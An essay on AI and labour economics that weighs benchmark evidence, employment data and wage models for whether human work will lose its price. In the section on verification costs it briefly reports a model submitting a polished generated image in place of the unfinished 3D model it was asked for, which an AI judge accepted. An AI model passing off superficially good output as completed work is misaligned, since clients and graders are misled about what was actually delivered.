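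Comparative advantage did not help horses either, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why with an example. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles; a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. This frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. If that extra hauling earns the farmer $1 and keeping the horse costs $1.20 a day, he is still better off without the horse.

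Acemoglu and Restrepo answer Leontief by arguing that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex tasks. Horses did move to new tasks, such as from the Liverpool coach to the station cab, but only to work that involved pulling or carrying, and the engine took over pulling and carrying in general. A farm hand could move to a lathe or a filing cabinet because he could follow instructions, work out what had gone wrong and learn an unfamiliar trade. The advantage Acemoglu and Restrepo have in mind is therefore mostly general cognition.

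Their answer therefore holds for any machine that lacks general cognition, but not for a cognitive substitute, which could do the new tasks too. Unlike horses, people could still own machines and vote, which could protect their incomes, though not the price of their labour.

### Why AI might be different

Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the farming pattern. He gives four reasons: AI is improving unusually fast, it covers most of human cognition, it is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, and developers quickly fill its gaps. He sees the technology more closely than most economists do, but he also runs a company that benefits when people believe it is powerful.

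Amodei's evidence on speed is that in two years AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. He grants that speed does not stop a labour market from eventually recovering, though it makes the transition more painful. A substitute for human cognition would eventually have the same effect on wages even if it took fifty years to arrive, and a narrow machine that arrived quickly would still leave people other work to move into. Speed therefore affects how much people suffer during the transition, but has little bearing on premise 2.

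The range of work AI can do affects whether the people it displaces can find other jobs. Amodei's example is entry-level work in finance, consulting and law, which requires similar intellectual abilities but different knowledge. If a machine took over one of these fields, graduates would move to the other two. If it took over all three at once, along with the jobs that firms would have created next, they would lose that option. Office workers could still try plumbing or care work, which is also physical, though many newcomers would push down pay there. Amodei expects AI to speed up robotics too, so he thinks physical work would give people only a little more time.

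A machine that makes widgets may still need someone to load it. If loading takes 1 per cent of the effort of making widgets by hand, each worker can make a hundred times more of them. In the past, such gaps in what machines could do sometimes lasted for decades. Gaps in AI can close faster, because developers collect examples of what the current model does badly and train the next one on them. Early image generators, for example, drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and people who thought this flaw was permanent were soon proved wrong.

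Economists have made a similar mistake. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane separated routine tasks, for which people can write down the rules, from non-routine ones, which rely on knowledge that people have but cannot fully state. They expected computers to take over the routine tasks, but not tasks such as medical diagnosis and legal writing. The distinction suited bookkeeping software very well, but it failed when programmers began to train systems on examples, because a system can learn rules from examples that nobody has managed to write down. The economist Daniel Susskind concludes that economists should stop drawing such lines, and instead assumes "task encroachment", a gradual and unpredictable spread of machines into human tasks. Other boundaries may still hold, but this failure means that a list of things AI can't do this year is weak evidence about what people will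 be paid to do in twenty years.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) explains why gaps in automation could last even when developers are able to close them. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of spending, for example, reaching 1 per cent costs a hundred times as much as reaching 10 per cent. A firm may then prefer to automate most of a task and pay a person to do the rest. The paper predicts that this arrangement will last rather than give way to full automation. But the firm's choice depends less on the ratio between the two costs than on how they compare with wages. If partial automation costs 1p per case, full automation costs £1 and the person costs £5, the firm will choose full automation despite the hundredfold difference.

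### Uneven machines

Brynjolfsson has argued that workers would benefit if AI stayed far better than people at some things and worse at others. He calls the alternative the "Turing Trap", after Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a person. He argues that machines built to imitate people replace them, while machines that do what people find hard make them more productive, and that society can choose which to build.

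Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, work out when he is right. In their model a problem has a difficulty on two dimensions, say law and judgement of character, each from 0 to 1. Solving it takes enough knowledge on both. Machines are plentiful and human time is scarce, so firms can let machines try first and pass on whatever defeats them. A person who does this helping earns

wage = (1/*c*) × (chance that the help works)

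where *c* is the time that each request takes. If a request takes half a day, a person can handle two a day.

Suppose people score 0.5 on law and 0.8 on judgement, and a machine scores 0.9 and 0.2. If problems of every difficulty are equally common, a person alone solves 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of them, so the wage without AI would be 0.40 solved problems a day. The machine alone solves 18 per cent and gets stuck on the other 82. If the two can combine their strengths, they solve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent, so human help works on 54 of every 82 requests. A person who answers two requests a day then earns 1.32, more than three times the wage without AI. If the machine's judgement improves to 0.5, the wage falls to 0.98. At 0.8, human help no longer adds anything, and people earn 0.50 by attempting problems themselves and asking the machine when they get stuck. Improving the machine's law score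 instead would have raised the wage.

Brynjolfsson's advice is right here only if people and machines can combine partial solutions. If each can only solve a whole problem or hand it over, a better all-round machine may raise wages, because it stops passing people questions they couldn't have answered anyway. Ide and Talamàs point out that existing studies of people working with AI do not separate the two cases.

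In their model, the wage also never drops below 0.40, because a person can always work alone and sell the answers at an unchanged price. Wiener's labourer could also keep digging, but the steam shovel had lowered the price of a hole. Unevenness in an AI's abilities protects workers only while it lasts. Amodei concedes that models do not have the same strengths and weaknesses as people, but he thinks they are improving fairly uniformly, so the unevenness may not matter in the end. Competing developers also have reason to fix weaknesses when customers would pay for it.

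### Weak links

The economist Alex Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that many jobs fail as a whole if one part fails. Imas gives the example of a cook who is no use to a restaurant because they follow only most of a recipe's steps. Economists call such work O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model this by multiplying together the qualities of a job's tasks. If a job has ten tasks and a worker does each at a quality of 0.9, the result is worth 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35 per cent of a perfect one. If machines do nine of the tasks at 0.99 and she does the last at 0.9, the result is worth 82 per cent. Raising her task from 0.9 to 0.99 now adds 8.2 percentage points, more than twice the 3.5 it would have added before, and she has all day to spend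 on it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that indices which average the risk to each task in a job overstate how many workers AI will displace.

But once a machine can also do the tenth task at 0.99, the same multiplication means that employing her lowers quality by 8 points, and the firm has to pay her as well.

AI may also take over the tasks left to people before it can do them well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that AI tends to take over runs of neighbouring steps, and that a step next to one done by AI is more likely to go to AI itself. Jobs are therefore safer when the steps suited to AI are scattered. Suppose a person is best at step three of a five-step process and AI does the others. Somebody has to explain steps one and two to her, then turn her work into something the AI can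 use in step four. It may be cheaper to let the AI do step three rather badly. Assigning the step by comparative advantage would then be a mistake, because it ignores the cost of handing work back and forth.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make this argument for a whole economy. They assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a single task in short supply limits total output, however much of the others is produced. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate rests partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated when, which they call a heroic measurement. In their projections, growth speeds up slowly, reaching 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern.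 Even if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes only around 2060, when the last tasks holding back output are automated.

This is reassuring for workers about timing, but the reassurance depends on which tasks are the weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Because those decisions are cognitive work, they limit narrow machines but would not limit an AI that could replace general human cognition.

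Weak links may attract the investment that automates them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve at a task as they gather data from doing it. When tasks are poor substitutes, the lagging ones are the most valuable to improve, so investment flows to them, data accumulate there, and under the paper's assumptions the economy ends up fully automated wherever it started. The bottlenecks that support wages for now are therefore also the ones firms would pay most to remove. This is close to Amodei's point about gaps, but adds a reason for firms to close them. If tasks are good substitutes, investment may instead go to the few that machines already do well and leave the rest to people. The argument relies on data from a task making machines better at it, which is doubtful for work that is rare or never the same twice.

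### Work that nobody has thought of yet

Nobody in 1900 could have predicted software developers or radiology technicians, and we may be no better at predicting the jobs of 2100. Crossing out the current jobs that AI could do therefore doesn't show all the work that will exist. But machines could do the new work too, so the useful measure is how long people do a new task before a machine takes it over.

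In the earlier example of an economy with 100 tasks, if two new tasks replace old ones each year and people keep each new task for 30 years, people have 2 × 30 = 60 tasks at any time. If machines take over each new task after 5 years instead, people have 10. Getting back to 60 would take 12 new tasks a year, which would replace all the work in the economy in less than a decade. With a cognitive substitute, machines would take over new tasks almost immediately, and no rate of invention would make up for that.

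The delay before machines take over a new task may stay above zero for a while, because a system that learns from examples is at a disadvantage with work that nobody has done before. People may get each new task first and produce the examples that train their replacement. But someone has no reason to spend three years training for a task that machines will take over in two. Jones and Tonetti are less hopeful about new tasks. They treat a satellite-guided tractor as a new way of doing an old task, tilling the soil, and keep the number of tasks fixed. On that view, people could run out of tasks even if machines learn slowly.

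### Better than most people, but not the best

Long before AI beats everyone at everything, it may do most thinking work better than most people, though not better than the most able. Amodei's remaining reason concerns this stage, in which AI advances from lower to higher levels of ability. He says Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong coders, and that other office work has started to follow. Earlier machines hurt people with a particular skill, who could learn another. AI that advances in this way hurts people with lower general ability, which is much harder to change, and Amodei fears that they could become an unemployed or very badly paid underclass.

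In the wage formula *a* + *b* × *s*, this machine competes for the £20 that nearly every worker gets before it affects the premium for the best reasoners. It is already a cognitive substitute for most workers, but a complement for the few who reason better than it does. Premise 4, that most human labour will lose its price, could therefore become true while premise 3 is still false for the most able tenth of workers.

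*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers with different skills who either do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. In many of the paper's cases, inequality falls as the machine improves and then rises, so automation could look harmless at first. Inequality falls early on because someone who writes bad reports gains more from a report-writing machine than someone who writes good ones. Later, only people who are better than the machine at something have much to add. If an employer notices that a worker delegates everything, the employer can rent the machine directly.

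Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks go first to skilled workers, then become standardised and pass to less skilled workers, who eventually share the gains. But standardised tasks are also the easiest to automate. If AI is cheap, these tasks may pass straight from specialists to AI without ever reaching less skilled workers.

The best reply to Amodei is that people have several distinct abilities. The Swedish conscripts' interview scores predicted pay separately from their test scores, and at the bottom of the labour market the interview scores mattered much more. A man with a poor reasoning score may be the best carer in town, and a machine that codes better than he does is not therefore a better carer. Amodei's evidence comes mainly from coding, where performance is unusually easy to rank, so it is less informative about jobs that mix reasoning with patience, persuasion or physical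 skill.

In professions that do rely on one kind of thinking, partial automation could leave most members without work. If AI does nine-tenths of the desk work and only the best tenth of members can do the rest better than the machine, each of them can serve ten times as many clients. Together they could do all the work that the whole profession used to do.

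## How far AI can already stand in for general human cognition

Premise 3 is that AI can supply general cognition at a lower cost than people, but employers need more than that from a replacement. To do a hotel night receptionist's job, software would have to handle ordinary requests correctly every night, cost less than she does, and run unsupervised until morning. It would also have to pick up things that no manual mentions, such as which regular guest never pays on time. If it let a stranger into someone's room, somebody would have to be accountable. Software that fell short on even one of these requirements would not replace the receptionist, even if it were cleverer than she is.

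### Defining AGI by its economic effect

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that the model probably marked the start of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Economists usually define it more strictly, as AI that can do all economically valuable work.

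Neither definition directly measures cognition. Suppose a model could do any office job as well as a good employee but cost £500 an hour to run. Hardly any firm would use it, so no one could detect AGI from employment figures. If cheaper chips cut the cost to £5, those figures would change dramatically, although the model would be no better at thinking. The kinds of work that are valuable also change over time. In 1800 most American workers farmed. Satellite-guided tractors and combine harvesters, which cannot reason, now outperform people at most of that work, so they come close to meeting OpenAI's standard for the economy of 1800.

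*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

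Astra's own results are just as hard to interpret. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, it scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with a different adapter connecting it to the test. The news site EconoTimes (2026), which reported both scores, also says that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of paid work.

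### Tests built from paid work

For GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks like those they do at work, such as turning a set of reference files into a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In the original test, experts compare a model's product with a professional's. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a version, GDPval-AA, that rates models against each other. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 1,853 points on it and its Opus 5 had 1,824, according to the software vendor Vellum. If the points work like chess ratings, Fable 5.1 would win about 54 per cent of comparisons between the two. These ratings don't measure how often a client would choose either model's work over a professional's.

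The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do freelance projects as well as professionals. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected 240 finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each has the client's brief, the input files and the professional's work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and three human graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the graders agreed 94.4 per cent of the time.

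When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In July 2026 Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent. *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November, gives the newest scores: 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, 21.3 for the cheaper Opus 5.5 and 20.8 for GPT-6 Astra. Over those thirteen months the best score doubled about every three months. That pace cannot last, because a score of 41.3 per cent can double only once more.

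Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, points out that 41.3 per cent is not a share of jobs. The index leaves out physical work and direct work with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, so it misses most of what a receptionist does. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, make a related criticism of three such tests, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a model could do a whole profession. A client who gives a freelancer a good brief has already done some of the hardest thinking, which is working out what they want.

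The research organisation METR uses another measure, the time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR estimated that this length had been doubling about every seven months. The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, found that this assumption fails on the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A model with a twenty-hour horizon in software therefore can't necessarily do twenty-hour tasks in other fields.

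Epoch AI, another research organisation, ran a test closer to ordinary employment. Its staff gave models their own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The models had to find the relevant context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a follow-up by Hong (2026), reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November, including the two named in its title, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

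Scores drop much further in specialist work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and reports that the best model scored 12 per cent when the benchmark came out at the start of November. In the wage formula *a* + *b* × *s*, such tasks belong to the premium *b*. The low score is reassuring for chip designers, but most people earn their living from *a*, the capacity that nearly every adult has.

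AI still lags in physical work, though less than it did. In RoboDojo Sim, a simulation in which a model controls a two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 64.9 per cent of tasks, against 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Both are language models that were not designed mainly to control robots. A simulation leaves out most of what goes wrong in a real kitchen, such as worn-out grippers and children getting in the way.

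### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, is the best evidence on the shared capacity. Its 544 questions are easy for people and were built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. This shows that a model can answer a question correctly once without being dependable on it. Misread images caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. Because the researchers looked for questions that models get wrong, the exam probably overstates how often they fail on everyday requests.

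Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If a job has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it finishes without a mistake in 36 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent a step, it finishes without a mistake in 95 per cent. Real agents do better than this because they can notice and fix some of their mistakes. The testing firm Signal65 found in September that Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 agent jobs under a rule that gave no credit for partial success. When the documents it was given could not answer a question, it invented an answer 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 7.6 per cent for Opus 5. For office work with clear instructions and the right documents, the newest models may already make fewer mistakes than a tired employee.

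AI mistakes are more alike than human ones, though. Receptionists at a hundred hotels each make their own mistakes, but if the hotels all use the same model, it can make the same mistake at every front desk on the same evening.

### The cost of trying and checking

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports what Fable 5.2 cost to run on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough for a real software project. At the High setting, a task cost $6.72 on average, about the same as seven minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. At the most expensive setting, the average was $44.70, and the score was lower than at the setting just below. Fable 5.2's best reported score was 49.1 per cent, so about half its changes were not good enough, and someone had to identify which ones.

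A client can work out whether to try the machine first. Let *H* be the freelancer's price, *C* the cost of an AI attempt, *V* the cost of checking it and *p* the chance that the work is acceptable. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer after all, so the expected cost is

*C* + *V* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

Trying AI first saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than the human's price multiplied by the AI's chance of success. The median project on the Remote Labor Index costs $200, so at the success rate of 41.3 per cent the limit is $83. At July's 15.8 per cent it was $32. If a client spends an hour checking and values that hour at $50, only $33 of the $83 is left for the attempt. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, though most projects used less. The calculation is much more favourable for larger projects. Some work is too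 cheap for AI to be worth trying at all, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2. The limit is rising with the success rate, however, and prices are falling. Anthropic charges 20 per cent less for each unit of text with Fable 5.2 than it did with Fable 5.1.

Having AI do the checking is the obvious way to lower *V*, but an AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety was far too lenient with newer models. Although the Center had tuned it to match human graders on older models, it passed 17.9 per cent of the projects by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, when human graders accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a crude, untextured lump. A judge would have to open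 the 3D file to notice, and operating professional software is one of the things current models do worst.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the need for people to check AI's work to become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. Automating a task gets cheaper as computing does, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, so the gap between what machines can do and what people can check keeps growing. They also warn that firms will be tempted to use unchecked work, because the firms keep the savings while much of the harm falls on others. The argument is strongest where people can tell good work from bad only by judgement. It is weaker for work like programming, where a person can run tests on new code in seconds, because that kind of checking also gets cheaper as computing does.

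### Working alone and answering for mistakes

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI after trying it before its release. He told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. To write the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped there because he worried that the business would give customers little for their money. The experiment is good evidence of how well AI can plan a business, but it did not test whether AI could run one for a year.

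Mollick also asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next turned into a children's game. The model made each correction in minutes, but Mollick had to notice the problem every time. An employee who had worked with him for a year would have known what he finds boring. Much of the context a job needs is never written down, and a model can learn it only if somebody gives it the chance.

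Liability depends less on what AI can do. A court cannot strike a model off a professional register, but a company could agree to pay when its model gets something wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell insured results and to earn more from the insurance than from the work. If that happens, an engineer's signature on a bridge design would lose some of its value, even if AI got no better at designing bridges.

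As of December 2026, AI is a cheap substitute for people in a growing range of well-specified computer work, and it can attempt nearly all other computer work. It cannot yet fully replace human cognition, because someone still has to set up the work, notice what is wrong with it and take responsibility for it. The share of work this leaves to people varies greatly between jobs.

### What has happened to employment

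American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) describes a market in which hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers usually dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres had 319,000 more jobs than its earlier trend would have produced.

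Company announcements are a poor measure, however. An executive may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are weak, and a firm that stops hiring makes no announcement. If firms stop hiring, the effect would appear first among people looking for their first job.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed ones. A revision later in 2025 put the fall at 16 per cent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations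 where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with the tasks. One explanation is that young workers mainly bring knowledge from books and courses, which models have also learned, while older workers have learned things on the job that nobody wrote down.

Critics reply that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, both of which would also hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which rules out causes that affect all of a firm's staff equally, and the pattern remained when they left out technology firms. This doesn't fully answer the critics, since a firm short of money often cuts junior hiring first. The Yale Budget Lab found in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) that the mix of occupations across the whole economy was changing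 only slightly faster than it had after earlier technologies such as the internet. Both findings can be right, because people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and their job losses could be severe without changing the national figures.

AI may affect freelancers sooner than employees because freelancers lack the protection of a salaried job. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI fell by about 7 per cent. Education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who would get hired, and the hourly rate became more useful. This matches the expertise account's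 prediction that clients stop paying for the difference between one supplier and another when a machine makes a skill common.

### Why the effect on jobs is still small

Even when many people use AI, it may save only a small share of all working hours. If half of all workers use it for a tenth of their hours, and it cuts the time needed for that work by a third, the economy saves 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 1.7 per cent of its working hours. This is part of the reason AI's effect is hard to see, since a saving of that size spread over three years is easily mistaken for ordinary changes in hiring. Daron Acemoglu used similar reasoning in 2024 to forecast a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years, though he was writing before agents could finish whole projects.

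Most jobs contain tasks that AI has not taken over and that become more valuable when it does the rest. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five or ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Radiologists also check patients' histories, judge how urgent each case is and sign the reports. An ageing population needs more scans too, so the shortage is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it first seems.

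Generative AI, which produces text and images, has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, but firms have been slower to change how they work. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot does not change how many people the firm needs. Reducing that number takes new procedures, access to private data and managers willing to give up staff, and employees sometimes resist. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a theory from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that AI is holding down wages without changing the number of jobs. If he is right, employment figures would not show the harm to workers.

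The official American job count for November covers the pay period that includes the 12th. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which completes two in five freelance projects, on November 9. The count therefore provides almost no evidence of how that model affects employment. It mostly reflects decisions employers made when the best models completed far fewer projects.

Making work cheaper can also increase demand for it, as it did for the surveyor's reports. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Neither company is neutral, and AI-related projects could grow while all other work declines. The Straits Times' *Automation is coming for the gig economy* (2026) called 2026 a year of reckoning for platforms like Upwork and warned that people who cannot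 find formal jobs are losing a safety net.

### Telling a delay from a limit

All these explanations fit the present figures, but they lead to different predictions. If slow adoption is the main reason, firms that have reorganised around AI should need steadily fewer people for the same output, and other firms should follow as they catch up. If the tasks left to people are a lasting limit, staffing in those early firms should level off, with more of the remaining staff checking and correcting AI's work. The time people spend on each accepted piece of work would be a better guide than any benchmark score, but few firms publish it.

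If AI's effect is only delayed, the employment losses among 22-to-25-year-olds should spread to workers in their thirties and forties as models learn more of what experience teaches. If high interest rates caused the losses instead, young people's hiring should recover when borrowing gets cheaper, in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. Catalini and colleagues point out that juniors who never get hired don't become the experienced people who check AI's work. A resulting shortage of senior staff in ten years could raise their pay and look like proof that AI had reached its limit.

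The unemployment rate could miss much of this, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Wilsoniumite's *AI, Work and the Economy* (2026), a tracker that uses AI to write some of its assessments, reports that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 in the workforce fell by 0.6 percentage points in June 2026. It also puts labour's share of business output at its lowest since records began in 1947. Health care and social assistance accounted for 107 per cent of net job growth in the two years to August 2026, so the rest of the economy lost jobs overall. Federal cuts explain much of that loss, and a falling labour share has many possible causes, so none of these figures establishes how much AI has affected work.

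New occupations would be the most direct test of premise 3. When a new job title appears, researchers could record how many months pass before a model meets an employer's ordinary standard for the job, including the cost of checking its work. If that interval stayed at several years for each new occupation, it would suggest a lasting limit, while a steadily shrinking interval would suggest a delay.

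## What a full cognitive substitute would do to wages

Suppose premise 3 is true, and machines can do each new job almost as soon as it appears. Premise 4 is that most human labour then loses its price. Some economists who grant premise 3 expect wages to rise, while others expect them to fall below the cost of staying alive. A small example shows where they disagree.

People in the example buy only reports and lessons. In an hour, a unit of compute can write 1,000 reports or teach 100 lessons, and a person can write 1 report or teach 1 lesson. Compute is far better at both, but each lesson it teaches means ten fewer reports, while each lesson a person teaches means only one fewer. People therefore have the comparative advantage in lessons and earn the most by teaching.

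That determines what work a person does, but not what it pays. A school can produce an hour-long lesson with 0.01 units of compute, so it will pay a human teacher what 0.01 units cost. If a unit costs $0.50 an hour, the teacher earns half a cent an hour, and if it costs $5,000, the teacher earns $50.

When compute is so cheap that a teacher earns half a cent an hour, a report costs a twentieth of a cent, so an hour's teaching buys ten reports. Before AI, it bought one. Anyone who wanted only reports and lessons would be better off than before, whatever the price of compute. But if a day's food costs $5, the teacher earns it in six minutes when compute is expensive and in 1,000 hours when compute is cheap. The argument over premise 4 is largely about whether food, housing and energy would become cheap along with cognitive work.

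### When compute can do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in 2025, defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. For any one kind of work,

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

where *X* is the amount of the work that gets done, *L* is the human labour spent on it, *Q* is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of it. In the example, α is 0.001 for a report and 0.01 for a lesson. The plus sign matters most, because it means that compute can stand in for people completely, at a fixed rate of exchange. Restrepo also assumes that the world's compute keeps growing without limit.

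He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, because output cannot keep rising unless the amount of this work rises too, or its price climbs without end. His examples include growing food, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work is everything the economy can grow without, such as hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps, he suggests, academic economics.

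In the long run compute does every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds people are relatively better at. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which, as Restrepo points out, never required both sides to specialise. When one trading partner is large enough, it makes both goods and fixes their relative price. Suppose an economy has 100 people, and everyone spends half their income on reports and half on lessons. With half a unit of compute, the machines write 500 reports an hour and the people teach 100 lessons. Buyers spend the same total on each, so a lesson sells for the price of five reports. With one unit of compute, it sells for the price of ten. If the economy adds more compute, some of it goes to teaching, because compute gives up only ten reports for each lesson it teaches. The price then stays at ten reports however much compute is added, and people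 go on teaching alongside the machines.

A person's pay then settles at

wage = *A* × CEU

CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, the compute needed to replicate a person's skill in whichever work they can do that requires the most compute, and *A* is the extra output the economy gets from one more unit of compute. The teacher's CEU is 0.01. The wage is above zero because each hour of human teaching frees 0.01 units of compute for other uses.

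Labour's share of income still falls towards zero as compute grows. With 99 units of compute and 100 teachers worth 0.01 units each, the economy has 100 units in total, and workers receive 1 per cent of income. With 9,999 units of compute they receive 0.01 per cent, though an hour's teaching buys exactly as much as before. Investment in machines no longer makes each worker more valuable, the effect economists usually expect. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect the same collapse in labour's share once machines replace workers instead of complementing them, which makes it matter a great deal who owns the compute.

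People may keep some supplementary work, but that would not protect their wages. Suppose that replicating an hour of a hotel pianist's work takes 0.05 units of compute and a unit costs $500, so a machine pianist costs $25 an hour. If pianists are plentiful and charge $15 an hour, hotels will hire them because they cost less than the machine, but they would lose the work if they held out for $30.

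### Brains and data centres

Restrepo gives figures for how far labour's share might fall. Computers worldwide can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, according to a 2023 estimate that must be low by now. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ in one passage and at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another. On the wider range, eight billion brains can perform between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second, at least 8,000 times the 2023 estimate for computers.

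Compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and about a thousandfold again by 2023. To match all human brains, it would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8 million-fold, which would take roughly 20 to 40 years at the recent pace. Restrepo cites an estimate of 10⁵⁴ for compute in the very long run, which would make human brainpower negligible by comparison.

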